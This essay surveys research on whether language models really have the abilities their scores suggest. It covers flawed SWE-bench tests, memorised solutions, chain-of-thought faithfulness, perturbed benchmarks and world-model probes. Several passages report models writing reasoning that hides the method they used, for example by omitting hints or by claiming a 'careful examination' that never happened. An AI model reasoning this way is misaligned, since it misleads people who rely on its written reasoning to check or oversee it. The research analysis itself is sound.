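The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or it was badly written. Only the first two cast doubt on the solution itself, so the rejected half is not a measure of wrong answers. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, many patches that would have failed the tests became patches that passed but were badly written. Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved how the code was written. METR notes that the models had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments, and that better instructions might remove many of the faults.

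*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by coding agents and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agent that made the original change also wrote 69.6% of the fixes. These changes had already passed whatever review the projects required, so the comparison is weak evidence about patches that have only passed tests.

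### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. In 59.4% of the tasks, they found serious flaws in the tests or the description that made the task extremely hard or impossible to pass even with a correct solution.

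In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue did not mention. One task was to make Pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, use the type labels that programmers attach to variables. The tests load a function that the developers happened to create, named `get_annotation`, so a patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but the developers had fixed three at once and the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

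OpenAI chose the tasks because o3 often failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is still more than the 5–10% Epoch AI had previously estimated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

METR's maintainers seem to have found far fewer unfair rejections. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a failed patch for only one issue. But OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches, which had to be well written as well as correct. The maintainers turned down almost a third of the human patches by the same standard, so their result probably understates how often the tests reject code that works.

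In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, weak tests raise s, the chance that a model without the ability passes, and overly strict tests lower the 95% chance that an able model passes. Suppose strict tests cut that chance to 40%, and s is 5%. A failure then lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 0.5 to only 0.39, compared with 0.05 under fair tests.

A model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the developers' solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's chain of thought mentioned that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

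OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 Pro tasks, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. But the team had picked only tasks that at least one agent had passed, which makes a large drop more likely.

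In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public Pro tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests or leave out requirements, and others have tests that let incomplete fixes pass. A review by AI agents under human supervision found that letting incomplete fixes pass was the main fault in 4.1% of the tasks, while software engineers put the figure at 9.4%. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done so with a sound patch that happened to match the tests, an incomplete patch that the tests failed to catch, or a patch it remembered.

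## Whether the written reasoning shows the method used

GPT-5.2 mentioned a Django version in its chain of thought, which suggested that it had remembered the developers' solution. But a chain of thought is evidence about the method only if it is faithful. Experiments show that it often isn't, so researchers also need to trace models' neurons or analyse their mistakes.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. The written steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must include every important cause of the answer, and they should be logically sound. The team applies the last condition loosely, because a model that reasons badly can still report its bad reasoning accurately. The text doesn't have to describe every calculation inside the model, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 was unfaithful because it left out the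 method the model had used.

### Influences that the text leaves out

One common test is to put an answer into the prompt and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions using it. In experiments cited by Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such a hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and traced its computation. The model had worked backwards from the 4 and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 that led to it, but its text read like an ordinary derivation. Other researchers, also cited by Barez and colleagues, warn that tests with hints can overstate how often written reasoning fails to show the method used.

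Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar behaviour without hints. They asked models 4,834 pairs of questions that differ only in the order of two items. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in one of them explained that the two places are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Its correct answers to the first question may therefore be partly due to a preference for saying no.

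The team counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that kind. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, which reasons at length before answering. Changing the order of the items might also lead a model to recall different facts. But among models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the typical model used the same facts and changed only its argument in 18% of those pairs.

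### Illogical steps in Putnam solutions

Arcuschin and colleagues also studied problems from the Putnam competition. They kept 215 whose answers are hard to guess and collected correct solutions from six models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about individual steps, such as whether a step made an obviously invalid deduction and whether this was acknowledged anywhere in the solution. One of the researchers read all the solutions that met every criterion. The table shows how many contained a confirmed shortcut.

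| Model | Type | Correct solutions | With a shortcut | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Standard | 69 | 13 | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning | 114 | 5 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Standard | 81 | 3 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 172 | 2 | 1.2% |
| Qwen 72B | Standard | 41 | 10 | 24.4% |
| QwQ 32B | Reasoning | 115 | 1 | 0.9% |

The paper gives 8.7% for Qwen 72B and 2.4% for QwQ. These figures equal 10/115 and 1/41, so the paper apparently swaps the two models' totals. With the right totals, the gap between the two Qwen models is much wider. The gap between the DeepSeek models is based on five solutions and could easily be chance. The researchers regard all the rates as lower bounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as the judge, flagged many more solutions, including 9.9% of R1's, though these figures apparently don't reflect a manual review.

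One problem from the 2024 competition asks for which positive whole numbers n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c with

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found that n = 1 works, though it gave c as 2 when its own calculation, 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 4 × 3, needs c = 3. For n = 2 it tried a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, which fails. It then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, though the solution contains no such examination, and gave the correct answer, n = 1.

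A proof takes only a few lines. Suppose there is a solution with n = 2. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, so 2a² and 4c² can leave the same remainder only if 3 divides both a and c. Then 9 divides 3b², so 3 divides b too. Dividing a, b and c by 3 gives a smaller solution, and repeating this would produce ever smaller positive whole numbers, which is impossible. For n = 3 or more, the same argument works with 2 in place of 3, because b must be even, then a, then c.

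In this example, anyone who reads the text closely can see that the model tried one case and guessed the rest. But the claim of a careful examination could fool someone who only skims the solution.

### Whether the models recognise the bad steps

Arcuschin and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate conversation, to judge the steps of its own solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in both modes, and DeepSeek R1 found a clearly illogical step in every solution with a confirmed shortcut. DeepSeek V3 did so in one of its three such solutions, and Qwen 72B in three of its ten. QwQ had only one such solution and did not find a clearly illogical step in it. The researchers conclude that the strongest models are aware of their errors.

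That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Claude without extended thinking also found an illogical step in 40 of its 56 other solutions. It judged single steps better, rejecting 17 of the 21 shortcut steps and only 88 of the other 1,240. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also helped to select the shortcuts, which accounts for some of this agreement. A model that can spot an error when asked also may not have noticed it while writing the solution, just as people find mistakes in their own work when they reread it.

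The shortcuts matter for accuracy. When the team had Claude solve the 13 affected problems twice more, 17 of the 26 new solutions contained illogical shortcuts. Only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer, compared with 8 of the 9 solutions without shortcuts. Memorised answers do not fully explain the shortcuts, because the team also found them on the 2024 competition, which took place after the models' stated training cutoffs.

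### Flawed steps in small models

Small models seem to write flawed reasoning much more often. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) analysed 10,734 chains of thought from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The questions tested school mathematics, general science and the ability to combine facts from several sources. By Advani's measure, the reasoning was flawed in 50% of Mistral's correct answers, 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's.

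In Advani's illustration, a model has to find 15% of 80. It writes 80 × 0.2 = 12, using 0.2 instead of 0.15, and gives the correct answer, 12. But 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the written steps lead to a wrong answer. The 12 must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from memory or from a calculation inside the model that used the right percentage.

The measure, called the Reasoning Integrity Score, is the average score of a solution's steps, where a correct step gets 1, a partly flawed one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Reasoning counts as flawed if its score is below 0.8, a threshold Advani chose after trying values from 0.7 to 0.9. A single wrong step therefore fails a four-step solution, which scores 0.75, but not a five-step one, which scores exactly 0.8. Because every step has equal weight, a short solution can fail because of a slip in an irrelevant remark, and a long one can pass with an error in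 its most important step.

It is also unclear how the judging worked. According to the main text of Advani's paper, three language models scored the steps, and on a sample of 500 they agreed substantially but far from perfectly (a kappa of 0.657). According to the appendix, different judges decided whether the supplied context fully supported each step, so a true step based on general knowledge could count as wrong. Three quarters of the chains of thought also came from prompts that supplied extra facts or told the model to check its work. The study is good evidence that these models often write bad reasoning before right answers, but the exact percentages mean little and provide no evidence about larger models. In the study of HLE physics questions, 16% of the larger models' correct solutions contained a false step.

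### Steps with almost no effect on the answer

Even a correct step may have nothing to do with the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested this by slightly changing the numbers in a step and making the model answer right after it. They measured how much the change altered the probability of the model's original answer. They did this once with all earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, because a step can be unnecessary when the others are there but still be enough to produce the answer when they are damaged. A step's score is

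½ × (size of the first change in probability + size of the second).

If changing the step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60 in the first test and from 0.30 to 0.20 in the second, the score is ½ × (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.20. The team treats a step as having minimal effect if its score is 0.005 or less, which means the two changes add up to at most one percentage point.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored that low, compared with about 35% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but in some the model seemed to check its own work. In one example, the team changed the numbers before a correct check, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check. When they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions, it still got most of the answers right.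 Its accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps.

These tests don't show that the model could have skipped the low-scoring steps while writing. A sentence such as "let's try the quadratic formula" may not change the answer the model would give at that point, but it can determine everything the model writes next. Similarly, when half the steps are removed, the remaining ones may exist only because the model wrote the others first. A further experiment by Zhao and colleagues partly answers this objection. They trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened solutions, after which it wrote 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732 and still got 88% right. That is a reduction of one third, although the paper's summary gives the figure as 66%.

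The share of idle steps also depends on how hard the questions are. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) argues that steps matter less on easier datasets because the model would have found the answer anyway. Most of MATH is clearly easy for a small model that gets 88% of it right, so the 30–60% figure may not apply to harder problems. The same paper found that when models answered incorrectly, they had settled on the wrong answer from the start in only 1–3% of cases, or 12.4% for the one reasoning model. For wrong answers, at least, the text was rarely just a defense of a choice the model had already made. When the prompt contained a suggested answer, however, most of the steps had little influence.

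### Training on the wrong reasoning

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, asked whether the content of the intermediate text has to make sense at all. They used mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, where a program can check both the path and the reasoning. The reasoning was a record of A*, a standard search method. A* keeps a list of cells it has reached and repeatedly explores the one with the lowest total of

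steps taken so far + horizontal and vertical distance to the goal.

The team trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One group of models learned from each maze, its search record, and the correct path. A second group saw the same mazes and paths, but each search record belonged to a different maze. Another model learned only the paths. The table shows the percentage of new mazes each kind of model solved.

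| Training mazes | Test mazes | No record | Own record | Another maze's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Corridors without loops | Longer corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Corridors without loops | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | not given | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Randomly placed walls | Caves | not given | 62.1 | 95.4 |

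Models trained on search records from other mazes wrote a record before each path, but it was never a valid search of the maze they were solving. They still solved about as many mazes as models trained on the right records, and sometimes far more. Training on a mixture of right and wrong records gave worse results than training on only one kind. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that the records help because their form is consistent, regardless of their content.

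Models trained on the right records usually wrote valid ones. On mazes like those in its training, the corridor model wrote a valid record before 97.7% of its correct paths, and the model trained on random walls did so before 81.1%. In a further test with less training data, this share fell from 93.2% on the easiest mazes to 51.8% on the hardest. One wrong operation makes a record of thousands of tokens invalid, so an invalid record might still describe most of the search correctly.

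The team then trained the models further, rewarding only correct paths, much as companies train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers. The random-wall model's accuracy on random-wall mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Rewarding correct answers can therefore improve the answers while making the written reasoning less reliable.

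These experiments show that intermediate text can help a model without describing how it solves the problem. They do not show that this is typical of large models. A model trained only on mazes has not learned to use words for anything else, whereas a commercial model has learned from huge amounts of text in which the steps of an argument usually lead to its conclusion. The team got largely similar results when it adapted Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, to the mazes. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that Llama and Qwen models trained to answer factual questions also did better when trained on incorrect reasoning than on correct reasoning. This makes the result less likely to be peculiar to maze models, but these are also small models that researchers deliberately trained on wrong reasoning.

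### Dots instead of reasoning

An older experiment removed all content from the text. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a model with 34 million parameters to determine whether any three pairs of digits in a list add up to zero in both positions, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three pairs do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

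On longer lists, the model failed when it had to answer immediately. With a row of dots between the list and the answer, it reached 100% accuracy. The dots contain no information, but the model performs a computation at the position of every token. In principle, it can add two of the pairs at each dot, check whether a third pair completes the sum, and collect the results at the end, without any of these steps appearing in the text.

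The result holds only in a narrow setting. The model learned to use the dots only because its training also included worked solutions that split the puzzle into separate sums. Worked solutions closer to human reasoning, where each step depends on the last, weren't enough. Pfau and colleagues also cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on ordinary questions when given such filler.

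Extra dots also have a theoretical limit. They don't help with problems that need a long series of steps, each building on the last, because the model works at all the dots in parallel and cannot write down a result at one dot and read it at the next. A written chain of thought does help, because the model can read its own earlier results. This is probably why GPT-4o did much better on questions that join two facts when it could write out the middle term. On problems like these, some of the text must carry information that the model uses, even if other parts are unused or misleading.

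### The dispute over what the text means

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, whose group ran the maze experiments, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He thinks the chain of thought adds words to the model's input that make a good answer more likely to follow, as people sometimes mumble to themselves to jog their memory, and does not describe how the model reasons. He calls this a working hypothesis and does not deny that the models' results are impressive.

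In a summary of the evidence for Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell said that writing a chain of thought improves accuracy, that the text is not necessarily faithful, and that much of it can be removed. Each point has support, but from different kinds of models. The evidence on hints and yes-or-no questions comes mainly from commercial models of 2024 and 2025. The evidence for removing steps comes from open models, including some from 2026, on fairly easy mathematics. None of these points implies that models only retrieve answers, since a model could work out an answer by a sound method and still describe that method badly.

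Researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that this widely cited critique was wrong. He blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. If he is right, the Apple results no longer describe the best models. But those results concerned accuracy, so his reply does not answer the experiments on faithfulness. The models that Arcuschin and Advani studied are also old by now, but many reasoning steps had almost no effect on the answer in the newer Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 too.

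Bubeck also said that OpenAI's model reasons as a person would, and that anyone could check this in the chain of thought behind its proof about the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. According to Quanta Magazine, however, OpenAI had published only a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A rewritten summary can help people understand a proof, but it is weak evidence about how the model found it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the original text of their reasoning models private, so outsiders can't test whether the newest commercial models write faithful reasoning. The success of those models on hard problems doesn't show whether they do.

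### Why a proof needs no faithful author

Someone who only wants to know whether an answer is correct may not need faithful reasoning. The argument above about 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ rules out every n from 2 upwards, and a reader can check each step without knowing who wrote it or whether they derived it, remembered it, or tried a hundred ideas first. Claude's solution reaches the right answer but fails the same check, because it tried only one case, which doesn't show what happens in the others.

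Arcuschin and colleagues advise using chains of thought to spot unreliable answers, not to certify reliable ones. A complete proof is an exception because it contains everything that makes its conclusion true. A recommendation for a medical treatment, by contrast, could list only true reasons and still omit the hint or bias that determined it.

The person who relies on the answer must also be able to check it. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could not verify a model's answers. Seeing the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept the answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers therefore recommend basing trust on a check of the solution by the user or a separate program.

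## Altered questions that make the crude method fail

Many correct answers come without a proof that a user can check, and the written reasoning may not show how the model reached them. Testers can still learn something about the method by altering the question to block a suspected shortcut, for example by replacing x² − 7x + 12 = 0 with x² − 7x + 11 = 0. If a model's score then falls, the model may have relied on the shortcut, but the tester first has to rule out other reasons for the drop.

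### Other reasons for a drop

The altered question may simply be harder. Suppose 90% of a class solve the original equation and 60% solve the altered one. The new roots contain √5, so even students who use the formula will make more mistakes. To measure this effect, the teacher could give both equations to a second class and tell them to use the formula. If that class's success rate falls from 90% to 80%, harder arithmetic explains about 10 points of the first class's 30-point drop. Reliance on whole-number roots is then a likely explanation for the other 20.

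The new wording may also be ambiguous, so a careful solver answers a different question from the one the tester intended. Testers can check for this by giving the altered questions to people.

A small drop in score on the altered questions may be due to chance. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores on two different sets of 100 questions will differ by 6 points or more about a third of the time.

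### New numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates. They generated 50 versions of each question, with new names and numbers but the same steps, and tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Changing the names made little difference, but changing the numbers lowered most scores somewhat. The drop from the original questions was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B.

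The team also found it worrying that scores varied between the 50 sets of questions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance could explain this. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions would typically differ by about 18 points, or somewhat less if some questions were harder for it than others. The variation shows that these models make mistakes on easy problems, but not that particular numbers cause the mistakes. A more informative result is that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on a typical altered set. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions were in the training data.

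A further test, GSM-NoOp, added remarks that sound relevant but aren't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. The researchers concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

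A simpler heuristic, using every number in the question, would explain the kiwi error. It usually works on school exercises because nearly every number in them matters. Ambiguous wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A reader could wonder whether small kiwis count, but Llama3-8B did no better after seeing eight worked examples in which the right solution ignored such a remark.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) adds the control that the original test lacked by comparing misleading remarks with plain filler. Filler without digits had no measurable effect, so the extra length does not cause the errors. Filler with digits lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points, and misleading remarks lowered it by about 10. Part of the effect therefore comes from the presence of another number, and part from a remark that seems to call for a calculation.

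An irrelevant detail can affect a model even when its answer stays correct. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and mentioned the floor area of the laboratory. The model correctly answered 36 joules whether the area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 m², but its probability for that answer was almost two thirds lower at 80 m² than at 10 m². They used an algebra program to confirm that the extra detail could not change the answer in 155 sets of such problems. Qwen's probability for the correct answer fell by at least 39% in half of the 140 sets in the main test, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell by that much in 23% of them. The effects were largest when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. Measuring only accuracy would have missed many of these effects. However, both models are small, and a shift in probability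 does not show that the model used the detail as a step in its reasoning.

### Problems where the familiar method fails

A solver who has memorised a method can cope with new numbers, so Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, made two versions of each of 279 hard competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The original method still works in one version but fails in the other, where a small change in wording has, for example, raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large for brute force. The models were not allowed to run code, because a short search program would have solved many of the problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the 18 models.

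| Model | Original | Old method works | Old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

When the old method still worked, the three reasoning models did about as well as on the originals. The results for a small model, MetaMath-13B, illustrate memorisation. On problems from MATH's published training set, its accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% even though the old method still worked. On problems from the test set, which it was less likely to have seen, its accuracy rose from 5.2% to 7.8%.

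Every model did worse on questions altered so that the old method failed. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the solver has to find the probability that the three sit next to each other. There are 120 possible groups of three and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in a random order, and the solver has to find the probability that the second presenter sits next to both the first and the third. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and that person's neighbours can speak in either order, so 20 of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible orders qualify and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that all three must sit together, and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 further attempts.

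Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% of them to memorised methods or assumptions, compared with an estimated 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More than half of each model's errors thus had other causes, such as slips in calculation or missed cases. Harder problems would likely produce more of these, and the team deliberately made this version harder. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes the added complexity. The drop of about 16 points for o1-mini is therefore an upper estimate of the harm from using a familiar method in the wrong place. Separating that harm from the effect of difficulty would require problems that are equally hard but don't resemble familiar ones.

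### Blocking a plausible guess

In multiple-choice tests, a model can often pick the option most closely associated with the question without working anything out. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, blocked this by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". Suppose a question asks which planet is closest to the Sun, and the options are Venus, Earth, Mars and "None of the other answers". Anyone who knows that the answer is Mercury can see that it is missing, but a model that relies on association will probably choose Venus.

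The accuracy of the 16 models fell by between 10% and 93%. Several large models scored below chance, so they must have preferred the wrong options rather than guessed at random. Either a wrong option looked plausible, or the models avoided "None of the other answers" because it is seldom correct in ordinary tests. The second explanation would be a bias about the format, and little evidence of what the models know about planets. Models trained for reasoning had much smaller drops, but size didn't predict the drop well. A model could also get full marks on the altered questions by always choosing "None of the other answers". Mixing in questions where that option is wrong would expose this shortcut.

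A more drastic change is to remove the question and show only the options. If the options are 48, −48, 24 and 96, a test-taker might choose 48 because the others look like the results of mistakes in calculating it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 34% accuracy without the question on SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge where guessing would give 10%. On MMMU Pro, which has ten options and asks about pictures, accuracy was 51% without the question or the picture. On HellaSwag, an older test with four options, accuracy without the question can reach 70%.

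These scores suggest values for s, the chance that a model without the ability answers correctly. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a correct answer raises the probability that the model has the ability from 0.5 to 0.90 if s is 10%, but only to 0.74 if s is 34% and 0.65 if s is 51%.

But a model that can answer from the options alone does not necessarily do so when it sees the question. Even without the question, it may use real knowledge, for example by working out what the question must have been. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) notes that researchers still do not know exactly how models choose correct answers from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), reasoning models also beat chance without the question, though much longer reasoning hardly helped them. Training a model to reason raised its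 accuracy more on complete questions than on options alone, which suggests that the reasoning uses the question.

Models can also answer questions about a sentence by guessing what is plausible. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) compared sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed" with sentences such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", which have the same grammar but can't be worked out from general knowledge. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions about both kinds equally well when there were one or two nested clauses. From three clauses on, they did worse on the implausible sentences, and by six clauses the average gap was over 9 points. Odd phrases in the implausible sentences, such as "neighed at", may make them harder to read, but the short sentences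 contain such phrases too and showed no gap. The models seem to follow the grammar while it is simple and rely more on plausibility as it gets complicated.

### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

Researchers can test models more strictly on sequences other than ordinary language, because they know exactly what a model would have to learn. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models on routes between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan. Each route was a list of directions, such as north or south-west. The models' next direction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route between two points.

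A high share of legal moves can be weak evidence that a model has learned the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without any knowledge of the board, suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A better test uses longer sequences. Two routes that end at the same intersection must allow the same onward journeys, and the taxi models often violated this rule. When the team reconstructed a street map from the models' routes, it contained impossible streets and nonexistent flyovers. The models also did much worse when forced to take detours. The team concluded that the models had not learned the map.

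Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reached a different conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers* after examining the internal computation of one of these models, which was trained on random routes. The model represented nearly all of the intersections accurately. To test whether it also represented the streets, the researchers inserted an intersection into its computation, gave it a move, and checked which intersections became more active. The correct intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. The model also used this map. When the researchers changed its internal representation of its position to an intersection next to the destination, it could turn towards the destination.

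The detour test replaced the model's choice three quarters of the time with the legal move it gave the lowest probability. The model then made an illegal move in 25.6% of rides. Beckmann and colleagues traced these errors to the model losing track of its location. Detours produce long rides that are still far from their destination, which almost never occur in training. On these rides, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the model confuses that intersection with another that has an overlapping representation. Strengthening the signal or removing the interference from the other intersection prevented many of the illegal moves.

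The drop was therefore real, but in this model it had a different cause from the one Vafa and colleagues inferred. Knowing the cause matters for improving the model or predicting when it will fail, although an illegal turn is just as bad for a passenger either way. Beckmann and colleagues did not examine the models trained on shortest routes in the same detail, so those models may still lack a good map.

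Vafa and others applied a similar idea to physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model to predict the paths of planets, which it did very accurately. Newton's law explains these paths by a force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r².

The team then trained the model a little further to predict forces, and looked at how it extended what it had learned to new cases. The formula that best fitted its force predictions made no physical sense, though a model that had learned Newton's law should have needed few examples to learn this task.

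Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be without the idea of a force, and he described them decades before Newton explained them. Relying on this crude method matters when the task changes. In the same study, models that came closer to the true laws of a domain also did better on new tasks that depended on those laws. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) points out that the force did not emerge even after training on 20 billion tokens, and that the orbit study left the reason unclear. The taxi results make it risky to infer from a failed test alone that the model contains nothing like Newton's law.

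### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. They seem to have followed the heuristic of walking short distances.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven open models prefer walking when they have to answer immediately. They used the score

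log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is positive if the model favours walking. Six of the seven models favoured it in every version of the car-wash question. The team then replaced either the distance with "100km away" or the goal with "buy a coffee". In those six models, changing the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as changing the goal. But 100 km is an extreme change. With vaguer replacements, such as "not far from my home" and "take care of something", the ratio was between 1.2 and 19. Li and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a rough indication that distance counts for more, not as a measurement.

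Varying the distance between 10 m and 100 km gives firmer evidence. As a control, the same question was asked about going out for coffee, where walking is sensible if the café is near. In every model, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both errands, and it was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. Qwen3-32B's preference for walking scored 8.4 for coffee 10 m away. Its scores were 2.9 lower on average for the car wash, which was not enough to change its answer. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly said to drive, but mainly because it had little preference for walking in the first place. It scored only 0.9 for the nearby coffee, so a similar reduction of 2.5 was enough to change its answer to driving.

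A preference for driving that grows with distance does not by itself prove bad reasoning, since people would also find driving more obviously right at 50 km than at 50 m. The six models are wrong to favour walking at all when the car has to come along. The models gave these answers without written reasoning, which might have corrected some of the mistakes.

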